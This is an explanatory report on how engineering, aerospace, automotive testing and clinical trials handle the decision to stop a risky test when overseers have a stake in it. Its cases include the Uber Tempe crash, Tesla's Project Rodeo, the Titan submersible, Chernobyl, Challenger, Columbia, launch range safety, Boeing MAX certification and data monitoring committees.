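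Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, warned executives and lawyers in an 890-word email, which *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes. Miller wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February and that several backup drivers seemed poorly vetted or trained. He proposed a smaller fleet, more than one backup driver in each car, and a right for junior employees to halt testing, according to *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* (Edelstein, 2018). The executives reportedly ignored the email, and Miller left the company three days after sending it.

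Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with the company's records. Damage nearly every other day would mean about a dozen incidents in February alone, while the records Uber gave the NTSB list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over a year and a half. In 33 of those, another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have been counting minor damage, or damage that occurred under human driving. Five days is also a short time to reorganise a test programme, though a company could suspend testing in that time.

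Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Each car had two operators and a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. A new safety department took over training and operational safety from the operations department, and any employee could ask for testing to stop. Much of this resembles what Miller had asked for. The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, but Uber later sold the division, so there is little evidence of how well they worked.

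### Tesla's Project Rodeo

Uber expected its operators to intervene promptly but failed to make sure that they did, whereas Tesla appears to have trained some of its drivers to wait. *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) summarises Business Insider's interviews with nine current and former test drivers and three engineers. The drivers worked on Project Rodeo, which tested the limits of Tesla's driving software, including the system it sells as Full Self-Driving (FSD). Members of the project's "critical intervention" team let the software do all the driving and took over only to prevent a collision.

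These drivers had working brakes and were watching the road, but their supervisors would tell them they had taken over too soon, even when a situation had made them uncomfortable. Drivers on other teams also felt that keeping their jobs depended on letting risky situations continue, or sometimes on creating them. John Bernal, a former test driver, said nobody had told him to break the law, but it was strongly implied. He was trained to brake only once the wheels touched the white line. Another driver described the car lunging at a cyclist, who jumped off his bike in terror. The driver braked when the car was within three feet of the cyclist, and the trainer called the timing "perfect".

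The engineers had a serious reason to want drivers to wait, because an intervention hides what the car would have done next. If a driver brakes two seconds before a possible collision, the engineers can't tell whether the software would have braked a second later or not at all. Braking late might need a small adjustment, while not braking could be a dangerous fault. One former engineer compared early intervention to a parent who never lets go of a child's bicycle.

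In the previous section's model of stopping thresholds, this argument implies that stopping is a greater loss, for society as well as for Tesla, because better data may prevent later crashes. The best threshold for society could therefore be higher than on a run that produced no useful data. But the model also assumed that stopping always prevents the accident, which is no longer true if the driver waits too long. At 45 mph a car travels 66 feet every second. Even at 15 mph it covers three feet in about a seventh of a second, faster than a person can react. The cyclist, who bore most of the risk, had also not agreed to take part.

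Engineers can get some of the same information without having the driver wait to brake. They can stage dangerous situations on a closed track, or let the driver brake early and then simulate what the software would have done. Uber did something similar after the Tempe crash, when it ran a later version of its software on the recorded circumstances and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Simulations rely on assumptions about how other people would have moved, so they can't replace road data entirely.

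None of the nine drivers interviewed had been in a crash while using the software, but this is only limited evidence that crashes were rare. Even if 28% of all the project's drivers had been in a crash, a random sample of nine would include none of them about 5% of the time. The sample also wasn't random. Lawyers might have told drivers who had been in a serious crash not to talk, while drivers with frightening stories might have been especially keen to.

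More recent accounts concern staffing. In July 2026 Javier Medrano, who had overseen FSD testing in Houston, sued Tesla, alleging "severe, systemic safety oversight defects" (Richman, 2026, *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*). He claims that extreme understaffing forced overworked operators to run unsafe tests around the clock (Kenney, 2026, *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*). The suit also accuses Tesla of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*). Medrano has a stake of his own, because Tesla had dismissed him. If his allegations are true, Tesla's stake in the tests affected its overseers through staffing, as Uber's did.

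Reuters also interviewed nine former Tesla employees who labelled driving footage to train the software. Seven said they would not ride in a Tesla operating on FSD, The Next Web (2026) reports. Their clips frequently showed the system making mistakes, including some that drivers corrected at the last second. The labellers would have seen an unusual number of failures because finding them was part of the job, and the last-second corrections may have come from customers as well as test drivers. Before public demonstrations, teams spent weeks collecting and labelling video of the specific routes, according to TechSpot. This preparation is more informative than the labellers' accounts because it suggests how much effort the company would put into avoiding visible interventions during a demonstration.

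The evidence on Project Rodeo is weaker than the evidence on Tempe because it comes largely from what drivers and engineers told reporters. In the Tempe case, the NTSB could check the operator's story against video from inside Uber's car. But Project Rodeo is the clearest of the four cases in one respect, because the delay was deliberate. Its drivers say their supervisors objected when they acted cautiously, whereas Uber's managers could say they had wanted an attentive operator.

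### The Titan submersible

Unlike the managers at Uber and Tesla, who were not in the path of the cars, Stockton Rush shared the physical risk. He ran OceanGate, an American company that charged up to $250,000 a seat for dives to the wreck of the Titanic. He was piloting its submersible, Titan, when it imploded on 18 June 2023, killing him and the four other people aboard. The trips were commercial, but OceanGate described the vessel as experimental, and every dive was in effect a test of its hull.

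The US Coast Guard's investigation report, published in August 2025, concluded that the disaster was preventable. Rush had led the design, often piloted the vessel and made the final decision on whether it was safe to dive. His company, his reputation as an innovator and the fees of passengers who had already paid all depended on that decision. By 2023 OceanGate was short of money, and its former engineering director told the Coast Guard's hearing that the company had asked employees to go without pay for a time.

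Titan's hull was made largely of carbon fibre, a material with little history in crewed deep-sea vessels. Operators usually submit such vessels to a classification society, an independent body that reviews the design and inspects the vessel against published rules. Rush declined, arguing that outside review held back innovation. He relied instead on a monitoring system, with sensors that detected the sound of breaking fibres and gauges that measured how the hull deformed under pressure. The system was meant to warn the pilot of a weakening hull in time to return to the surface, so safety depended on how OceanGate interpreted its own alarms.

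The most important warning came in July 2022, when the people aboard Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced from its eightieth dive. On later dives, the gauges showed the hull responding differently to pressure. Rush attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its frame. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate should have analysed the data and acted on it during that season's expedition. The company kept diving, then left the submersible outdoors through a Canadian winter without preventive maintenance.

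The NTSB's separate investigation, published in October 2025, concluded that OceanGate's analysis of the data was flawed, so the company did not realise that the hull was damaged and had to come out of service. This differs slightly from the Coast Guard's account, in which OceanGate neglected the alarm rather than misread it. Someone who wants the season to continue might do either, and a separate expert with no stake in the next dive would have remedied both.

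OceanGate had already lost people who might have filled that role. In January 2018 David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, wrote an inspection report that listed safety problems with the vessel. The company dismissed and later sued him. He complained to the federal workplace-safety agency but dropped the complaint under legal pressure before the agency completed an investigation. That same year, more than three dozen people from the submersible industry signed a letter warning Rush that his approach could end in catastrophe. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate used dismissals and the threat of them to discourage employees from raising safety concerns, so an employee who had doubts about the bang in 2022 would have had good reason to keep quiet.

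Sharing the danger of the dive did not correct Rush's judgement of how large that danger was. He stood to lose his life, so under the threshold model his threshold for stopping should have been low. That gives some support to the common suggestion that people who run a dangerous test should share its risks. But if he sincerely put the chance of an implosion at one in 100,000, even a very low threshold would not have kept him ashore.

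That seems the best explanation of what he did. If he had known the hull was failing and cared only about money, he could have sent another pilot. He may have understood the risk better than he admitted and thought the achievement was worth it. Either way, the arrangement did nothing to protect his passengers if he was wrong.

### The turbine test at Chernobyl

The people in charge of a test at Chernobyl did eventually try to stop. On the night of 25–26 April 1986, staff at the plant's fourth reactor were testing a safety feature. They wanted to see whether a turbine that was still spinning down could power the cooling pumps for the short time between losing outside electricity and the diesel generators taking over. Earlier attempts had not produced a satisfactory result. The staff planned to run the test as they shut the reactor down for maintenance, and if they missed this opportunity,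 the next would probably be about a year away.

The test programme called for a thermal power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts, compared with 3,200 at full power. In the afternoon, the electricity grid's controller asked the plant to keep supplying power, which delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to the night shift. Shortly before half past midnight, the power fell to about 30 megawatts. The operators raised it to 200 by withdrawing more control rods, but could not raise it further because the drop had let a neutron-absorbing by-product build up in the core. They went ahead with the test at that power, less than a third of the planned minimum.

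Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, was in charge of the test and could have called it off. The operators also had an emergency shutdown button. When power fell to 30 megawatts, there was an obvious reason to stop, because the reactor no longer met the programme's requirements. Shutting it down then, before the operators withdrew more rods, would probably have been safe. But they had strong reasons to finish the test after a long delay and several failed attempts in earlier years. Accounts differ on who ordered the increase in power and whether anyone objected. Two of the men at the controls died of radiation sickness within weeks, so historians have had to rely heavily on survivors, including Dyatlov, who went to prison for his part.

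The test began at 1:23 a.m., and 36 seconds later someone pressed the emergency button, which sent the control rods into the core. The rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. The graphite displaced water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up at first. The power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor within seconds. Specialists had observed this effect of the rods at a reactor of the same type in 1983, but nobody corrected the design in time. The operators had the authority to stop the test, but nobody had made clear to them that the emergency button could increase the power when the reactor was in that state.

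The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, examined the accident twice. Its 1986 report relied on the account Soviet officials had given in Vienna and mainly blamed the operators for breaking rules. Its 1992 report, INSAG-7, drew on new Soviet investigations and put much more weight on the design of the reactor and its control rods. Some of the supposed violations had not broken any rule. For example, the 1986 report had said that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed at the time. INSAG-7 also blamed a poor safety culture, both at the plant and among designers and regulators throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

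INSAG-7 strongly criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when they knew that the reactor was in a very different state from the one intended. The pressure to finish probably contributed to that decision, but it explains less of the disaster than the popular story of reckless operators suggests. The operators did not know that low power and withdrawn rods could make the shutdown system dangerous, and an independent overseer with the authority to halt the test might not have known either. The designers did know about the defect, and admitting it would have meant modifying every reactor of that type, so their conflict of interest was arguably more damaging than the operators'.

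The Soviet government, which gave the first account of the accident, also had an interest in how it was explained. It had built these reactors and was still operating more than a dozen of them, so blaming the night shift was more convenient than blaming the design.

### The limits of accident cases

Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. During many of those runs, the same head of operations was also the safety manager, and in the last few months each car had only one operator. Nobody wrote a report on those runs because they ended without incident. To measure how much an overseer's stake in a test raises the risk of an accident, researchers would need accident rates for tests with conflicted overseers and for similar tests with independent ones, but accident reports provide neither rate.

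Conflicts of interest are also so common that finding one behind an accident is unsurprising. Suppose the overseer has a stake in 90% of all risky tests, and this makes no difference to safety. Four accidents picked at random would then all involve a conflicted overseer about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The cases here, like the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, are even weaker evidence than a random sample because they are famous partly for their conflicts of interest.

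Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Miller's email reads like a prediction because Herzberg died five days later, but managers of experimental programmes presumably receive many alarming messages, and nobody has counted the ones followed by an uneventful month. The bang on Titan's eightieth dive stands out for the same reason. Investigators can partly correct for this, as the NTSB did when it worked out what an attentive driver could have seen and when. The two reports on Chernobyl show that even a careful expert group can assign blame differently six years later.

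Individual cases are better for disproving general claims than for estimating how often something happens. One chief executive's death is enough to show that sharing the danger doesn't guarantee good judgement, even if many others have stopped in time. The cases can also show how a stake might influence a decision, for example by leading a company to put one operator in a car instead of two. They can't show that a separate safety department would have prevented any of these accidents, or how many useful tests it would have stopped unnecessarily. The NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether even the rules that states impose on self-driving tests improve safety.

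Better evidence would have to come from tests in which nothing went wrong, and companies may already have some of it. Uber's inward-facing cameras were recording its operators long before the crash. A random sample of that footage would have shown how often operators looked away from the road, and whether they did so more often after Uber removed the second operator.

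## How have engineering organisations separated the stop decision from the schedule?

Before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, it followed its elaborate procedure for deciding whether a shuttle was ready. Contractors certified their parts of the vehicle in writing, managers at NASA's field centres reviewed the certificates, and senior officials held a final review. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew. The officials who approved the launch did not know that engineers had advised against it the night before.

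### Challenger and the burden of proof

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the night before the launch from testimony. Rubber O-rings held in hot gas at the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and forecasters expected about 26°F at the planned launch time. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. In a teleconference with NASA that began at about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either.

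Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but would not launch against it. The contractor therefore had something close to the authority to stop the launch, and it used that authority until about 10:30 p.m.

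Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision among themselves, and Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended launching.

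The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. He may have been sincere, because people with a stake in a decision often don't notice that the stake influences them.

Lund gave a different explanation. In his experience, Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail, could not find it, and gave way. Boisjoly remembered the meeting the same way.

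Suppose everyone treats 99% confidence as proof. If Thiokol must prove the launch safe, it goes ahead only when the risk of disaster is below 1%, but if Thiokol must prove it unsafe, it stops only when the risk is above 99%. An engineer who puts the risk at 20% would stop the launch under the first rule and allow it under the second. In the earlier example of the test driver, a personal stake raised the threshold for stopping from 1% to 20%. Reversing the burden of proof raises it to 99%, even for an overseer with no stake, so the burden of proof can matter as much as who makes the decision.

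The burden of proof also determines what happens when evidence is missing. NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he could not, because he still lacked the data he had been seeking since October on how quickly the rubber recovered its shape. This gap was a reason to wait if Thiokol had to prove the launch safe, but it became a reason to go once Thiokol had to prove the launch unsafe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not fail.

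NASA's managers had some reasonable arguments. The 53°F figure was the limit of experience, not a known point of failure. Gas had leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F, which made it harder to blame the cold. Any launch would be hard to justify if a single unquantified worry could stop it, so an organisation needs to agree on its limits before the night of the launch. Even then, people may dispute what the limits mean. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this figure referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that reading asinine, because so large a mass of propellant would barely cool in several hours of extreme cold.

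Mulloy also controlled a formal restriction on launches, which NASA had imposed in July 1985 because of damage to the O-rings. He had waived it for the six consecutive flights before Challenger's last, and the senior officials responsible for the launch knew of neither the restriction nor the waivers. Late on the night of the teleconference, he called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy didn't mention the argument with Thiokol, which he considered resolved at his level. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

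### Columbia and the technical authority

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from its programmes. NASA created the office in 1986. In 2003, foam from the fuel tank damaged the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth with seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the earlier reform had not achieved its purpose. The new office wrote policy and gave advice, but the programmes still funded most of the field-centre safety staff who checked them. Congress's auditors had warned about this in 1990.

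At NASA, a shuttle manager decided how much safety work to buy. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this made safety experts dependent on the programme for their livelihoods and limited their ability to do their own analyses. It found that one division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at different points in the safety process, and was expected to assess his own activities independently. NASA had told the board in its first briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the safety staff in the meetings about Columbia's damaged wing were largely silent.

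The burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers. Engineers assessing the foam strike asked for images of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that might have shown it. An organisation has a reason to collect such evidence if it must prove a flight safe, but it can benefit from not collecting it if the flight continues until someone proves danger.

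The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. It would also own the technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, and decide which events counted as anomalies. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for the aviation site FlightGlobal. The powers over waivers and anomalies are important because Mulloy had been able to waive his own restriction, and his project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports on it had reached Aldrich. By 2003 the shuttle programme was carrying 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. More than a third of them had not been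 reviewed in ten years.

The board based this design partly on other organisations. The US Navy's reactor programme, which separates technical authority from programme management, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation is a non-profit body that verifies rockets for the Air Force. Rockets it verified had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. This comparison is weak evidence because the rockets, payloads and budgets probably differed, and the figures came from a briefing at one of the corporation's own forums.

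NASA's first version stayed close to the recommendation. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) describes a chief engineer with a new, financially independent role in approving shuttle launches. Below him, NASA gave named experts, called warrant holders, control over the technical requirements for particular systems, and paid them from a central pool. On human safety, they had as much authority as a programme manager. About a year later a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the field centres' existing engineering departments. This brought it closer to the people who knew the hardware, but made it less independent of the work it was supposed to check.

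NASA kept the principle of two separate chains, with one line of authority for running programmes and another for independent technical judgement (NASA, 2013). According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, people in the second line receive funding independently of any programme, and a disagreement between the lines rises one level at a time, if necessary to the administrator. The administrator also answers to the White House and Congress for NASA's schedule and budget, so the person who makes the final decision still has a stake in meeting them.

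Griffin had to make such a decision in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer declined to support the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would create worse schedule pressure later. The two men accepted his decision without appealing, and the flight ended safely. One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right. But unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he knew about the objection and had to answer it personally.

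NASA has since had doubts about how well the arrangement works, and in 2017 it began an internal review of whether technical authority still met the Columbia board's intent (NASA, 2018). In February 2026 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after the Apollo 1 fire, named independence from cost and schedule pressure as the first of four principles for technical authority. *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that the panel was also worried about departing staff and uncertain budgets. NASA's workforce is heading for its smallest size since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. An independent engineer who has no time to examine the hardware will have to rely on the programme's analysis of it.

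A case from the same month shows why it matters who classifies an event. Boeing's Starliner capsule lost several thrusters, and briefly lost control, while carrying two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. Boeing wanted to finish the test and expressed confidence that the capsule could carry the crew home, but NASA overruled it and sent the capsule back empty that September. NASA did not declare the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until 2026. It did so because the failure could have led to a significant accident, as NASA (2026) explains. The new administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency should have done this from the start and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on track, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026). Isaacman took office after the events, so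 it was easier for him to criticise these decisions than if he had made them himself.

### Range safety

At American launch ranges, the officer who can destroy a rocket in flight works for the range, not the launch programme, and the range is responsible for people on the ground. This arrangement separates the stop decision from the schedule more completely than anything NASA built for its own launches. It was already decades old when Challenger broke up and its two boosters flew on. About 37 seconds later, an Air Force officer working for the range destroyed them by radio command.

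Most of the work takes place before the flight. To launch from a range, a customer must provide the planned trajectory and details of how the rocket might fail. Range analysts work out where debris could land and draw limits around the areas they need to protect. The customer must also install a flight termination system, typically explosive charges that break open the fuel tanks or end the thrust, and test it to the range's standards.

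During the flight the officer follows the rocket's *instantaneous impact point*, which is where it would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. If this point crosses a limit, the officer destroys the rocket without asking the customer. The satellite on top may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the customer bears that loss, so the officer has much less reason to give the rocket another few seconds. The limit also makes it harder for the officer to interpret the data wishfully.

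Under the rules, missing data is a reason to end a flight. Analysts calculate how quickly a rocket could go from normal flight to endangering the public. If the officer loses tracking data for longer than that, the officer must end the flight, even though nothing may be wrong. This happened in May 2017 to the first Electron, a small rocket built by Rocket Lab. A contractor had set up a piece of ground equipment incorrectly, so the safety officials lost their data and terminated the flight at an altitude of 224 kilometres. The rocket was flying properly, and Rocket Lab's own data showed it on course, but the company lost the chance to reach orbit on its first attempt. An organisation that wants missing evidence to count against a test has to accept false stops like this one.

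Computers on board the rocket now do much of the officer's job. In an autonomous flight safety system, they compare the rocket's position with limits that engineers loaded before the launch, and trigger the charges if the rocket crosses them. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch from Florida in February 2017. Career concerns and fatigue don't affect a computer, but people still have to choose the limits, and the launch company often prepares the software that contains them. The arrangement's independence then depends on how well the range or the federal regulator checks those limits before the flight.

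The hardware that carries out a stop decision also has to work. On the first full flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the onboard system fired charges to destroy the tumbling rocket, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 more seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had licensed the flight, required SpaceX to fix the system before flying again.

Range safety is in some ways an easy case, because a rocket's position is simple to measure, everyone agrees that it should not fall on a town, and the safe action is known in advance. Thiokol's engineers had none of these advantages when they argued about how cold would affect Challenger's O-rings. The range also protects the public, not the mission, so it had no reason to assess whether the O-rings would hold.

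### Delegated aircraft certification

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, the FAA must certify that the design is safe. The manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA approves a unit inside a company such as Boeing, and members of that unit review designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. They must represent the regulator while the company pays their salaries.

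The FAA delegates partly because it lacks staff. In 2019 its acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year. The people who best understand a new flight-control system also usually work for the company that designed it. Delegation lets the FAA use their knowledge and concentrate its own engineers on the most novel or dangerous features. American commercial flying became very safe under various forms of delegation, so the conflict of interest does not always lead to disaster.

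The separation worked badly on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model and had promised airlines that their pilots would not need simulator training for the MAX. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots did need it.

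The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, describes how that promise affected certification. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more scrutiny and more training, so they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing also found in a simulator that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS could lose the aircraft. Several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

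The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing conducted in November 2016, while it was certifying the MAX. Among surveyed employees who acted for the FAA, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as undue, so the 39% figure does not measure improper orders. The 29% figure is perhaps more troubling, because the FAA depends on these employees to tell it when the arrangement is failing.

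Replacing them with government employees would not have solved everything, because an agency can come to favour its industry's schedule even when none of its staff own shares in the company. The committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists, including a dispute over whether debris from a failed engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Companies had largely chosen the employees who act for the FAA, but the FAA now approves them and gives them FAA advisers they can speak to directly. Supervisors who interfere with the employees' work face civil penalties. The FAA still delegates work to these employees, who are paid by the manufacturer.

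The law also required a review by outside experts, who reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not eliminated them. Managers could still affect an authorised employee's pay and ranking for furloughs, so those employees still had a personal stake in their decisions. This suggests that banning pressure is less effective than changing who sets an employee's salary.

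The FAA can also adjust how much it delegates. It took back the job of issuing final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again. Boeing and the FAA alternate weeks, so FAA inspectors can see whether the aircraft Boeing certifies differ from those they check themselves.

### The Pentagon's test office

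American military services both buy weapons and test them, and a service that has spent ten years and several billion dollars on a weapon wants it to pass. In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee these tests. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to the defence secretary without going through the officials who manage weapons purchases. The services' own test organisations still run the trials, but the director must approve the test plans for major programmes and judge whether each test was adequate.

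A major programme may not move into full-rate production until the director has reported to the secretary and to Congress on whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. The report doesn't have to be favourable, and the office can't cancel a weapon, so the secretary can buy one that the director reports has failed. The director has less power than the range officer, but the required report prevents the kind of ignorance NASA's leaders were in when they launched Challenger.

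In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 government staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its support from contractors, who had done much of the technical work. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Duplication is a fair complaint about some kinds of oversight, but a second opinion always repeats some of the first, and the services whose tests the office reviews have a stake in the results.

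CNN reported that the cuts came soon after the office decided to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile-defence system. The timing doesn't establish a motive, and Hegseth was cutting staff across the department. But a sponsor that wanted less scrutiny could have achieved it through staff cuts, without abolishing the office, which only Congress can do, or ordering the director to change a finding. The law requires the director to have "sufficient" staff, but largely lets the secretary decide how many that is.

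## How do clinical trials decide when to stop?

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by giving it to one randomly chosen group and comparing them with a group who receive a placebo or the existing treatment. Patients join over months or years, so results from the first patients arrive while others are still enrolling. These *interim results* might show that a new drug is killing people, or that it works so well that nobody should still be getting the placebo. Either result would be a reason to stop, but the people running the trial have a stake in what the results show. Unlike launch ranges, which take the stop decision away from the sponsor, most clinical trials leave it with the sponsor or the trial's leaders but give the interim results to a separate committee.

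### How investigators lost control of the results

In early randomised trials, the doctors running the trial (its *investigators*), the funder or a committee chosen by the funder usually monitored the results as they came in. Ellenberg (2012) notes in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* that these monitors had no well-accepted numerical criteria for stopping, and that many other people often knew the results too. Trials commonly stopped as soon as the difference between the groups became statistically significant, which made false claims of benefit more likely.

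In 1967 an outside advisory group sent the National Heart Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), recommendations on how to organise trials across many hospitals. The Greenberg report, as it is now known, proposed a formal committee to review a trial's results as they accumulated. The appendix to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that somebody had to look at the results during a trial to keep patients safe, but people closely involved in designing and running it could not be expected to be fully objective about them. The report's call for periodic reviews also prompted new statistical research, according to *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*.

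The Coronary Drug Project, a large trial that the heart institute was then funding, shows how early results could mislead an investigator. It compared several drugs with a placebo in men who had survived a heart attack. In the early years, the death rate among men taking one of the drugs, clofibrate, fell below the placebo group's by a statistically significant margin more than once. By the end, about a quarter of the men in both groups had died. An investigator who believed in clofibrate could have stopped the trial at one of those early points and sincerely announced that the drug saved lives.

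Knowing the interim results can also undermine a trial that isn't stopped early. Doctors who hear that the new drug is doing better may be reluctant to enrol patients who might get the placebo. Ellenberg gives the example of a heart-failure trial whose leaders learn that a similar drug has improved survival elsewhere. They consider making survival their main measure. They can do this without casting doubt on the result if they don't know how survival looks in their own trial, but if they already know it looks good, nobody can be sure why they made the change.

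The FDA similarly says that a separate committee may protect the sponsor from its own conflict of interest by keeping it from seeing the evidence as it comes in. In Henry and Ottaviani's model of research and approval, the sponsor benefits from stopping as soon as the evidence is just good enough for approval, which it can't do without seeing the evidence.

### How a data monitoring committee works

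A *data monitoring committee*, often called a data and safety monitoring board, is a group outside a trial's team that sees the interim results and recommends whether the trial should continue. Most members are doctors who know the disease or people experienced in running trials, and at least one is a statistician. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, describes independent members as people "completely uninvolved in the running of the trial" who cannot be unfairly influenced by anyone involved in it.

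The sponsor nevertheless pays them and usually appoints them, sometimes through a *steering committee*, the group that directs the trial. The FDA thinks members should have no other continuing financial relationship with a commercial sponsor or its direct competitors. Sponsors should also check for intellectual conflicts, since someone with strong views about a treatment may not be able to review the data objectively.

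Some critics want an independent public body to choose the members instead. Ellenberg thinks this may go too far, because it is hard to imagine one organisation finding suitable experts for every company's trials. A more modest proposal would have the FDA vet a company's nominees and reject those with conflicts. Public funders sometimes appoint members themselves. In *Influence of Cooling duration on Efficacy in Cardiac Arrest Patients (ICECAP)*, for example, two NIH institutes appointed the board that monitors the trial.

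Committee members can also depend on the sponsor for legal protection, as well as for their appointment and pay. A patient who suffers harm might sue them, and drug companies often agree to cover their legal costs. Ellenberg points out that the company's lawyers' first duty would be to defend the company, which might not suit a member who had advised it to stop the trial. Members could buy their own insurance and include the price in their fee, but insurers have little information for setting a premium.

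The committee's members and the sponsor agree on a *charter* before the committee sees any results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out when the committee will meet, what data it will see, who may attend, what it can recommend and what statistical criteria apply to stopping early. The committee may not redesign the trial after seeing the results, for the same reason that the investigators may not see them.

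Traditionally, the trial's own statistician prepared the interim results for the committee, but this person also advised the investigators on changes to the trial. Most company trials now have a second statistician who analyses the interim results instead and takes no part in running the trial. This person is separate from the statistician who sits on the committee and votes. However, an outside statistician may know the trial less well and miss something its designer would have noticed. Ellenberg describes an alternative in which the original statistician prepares the interim results, and a new one who has not seen them takes over if anyone proposes a major change to the design.

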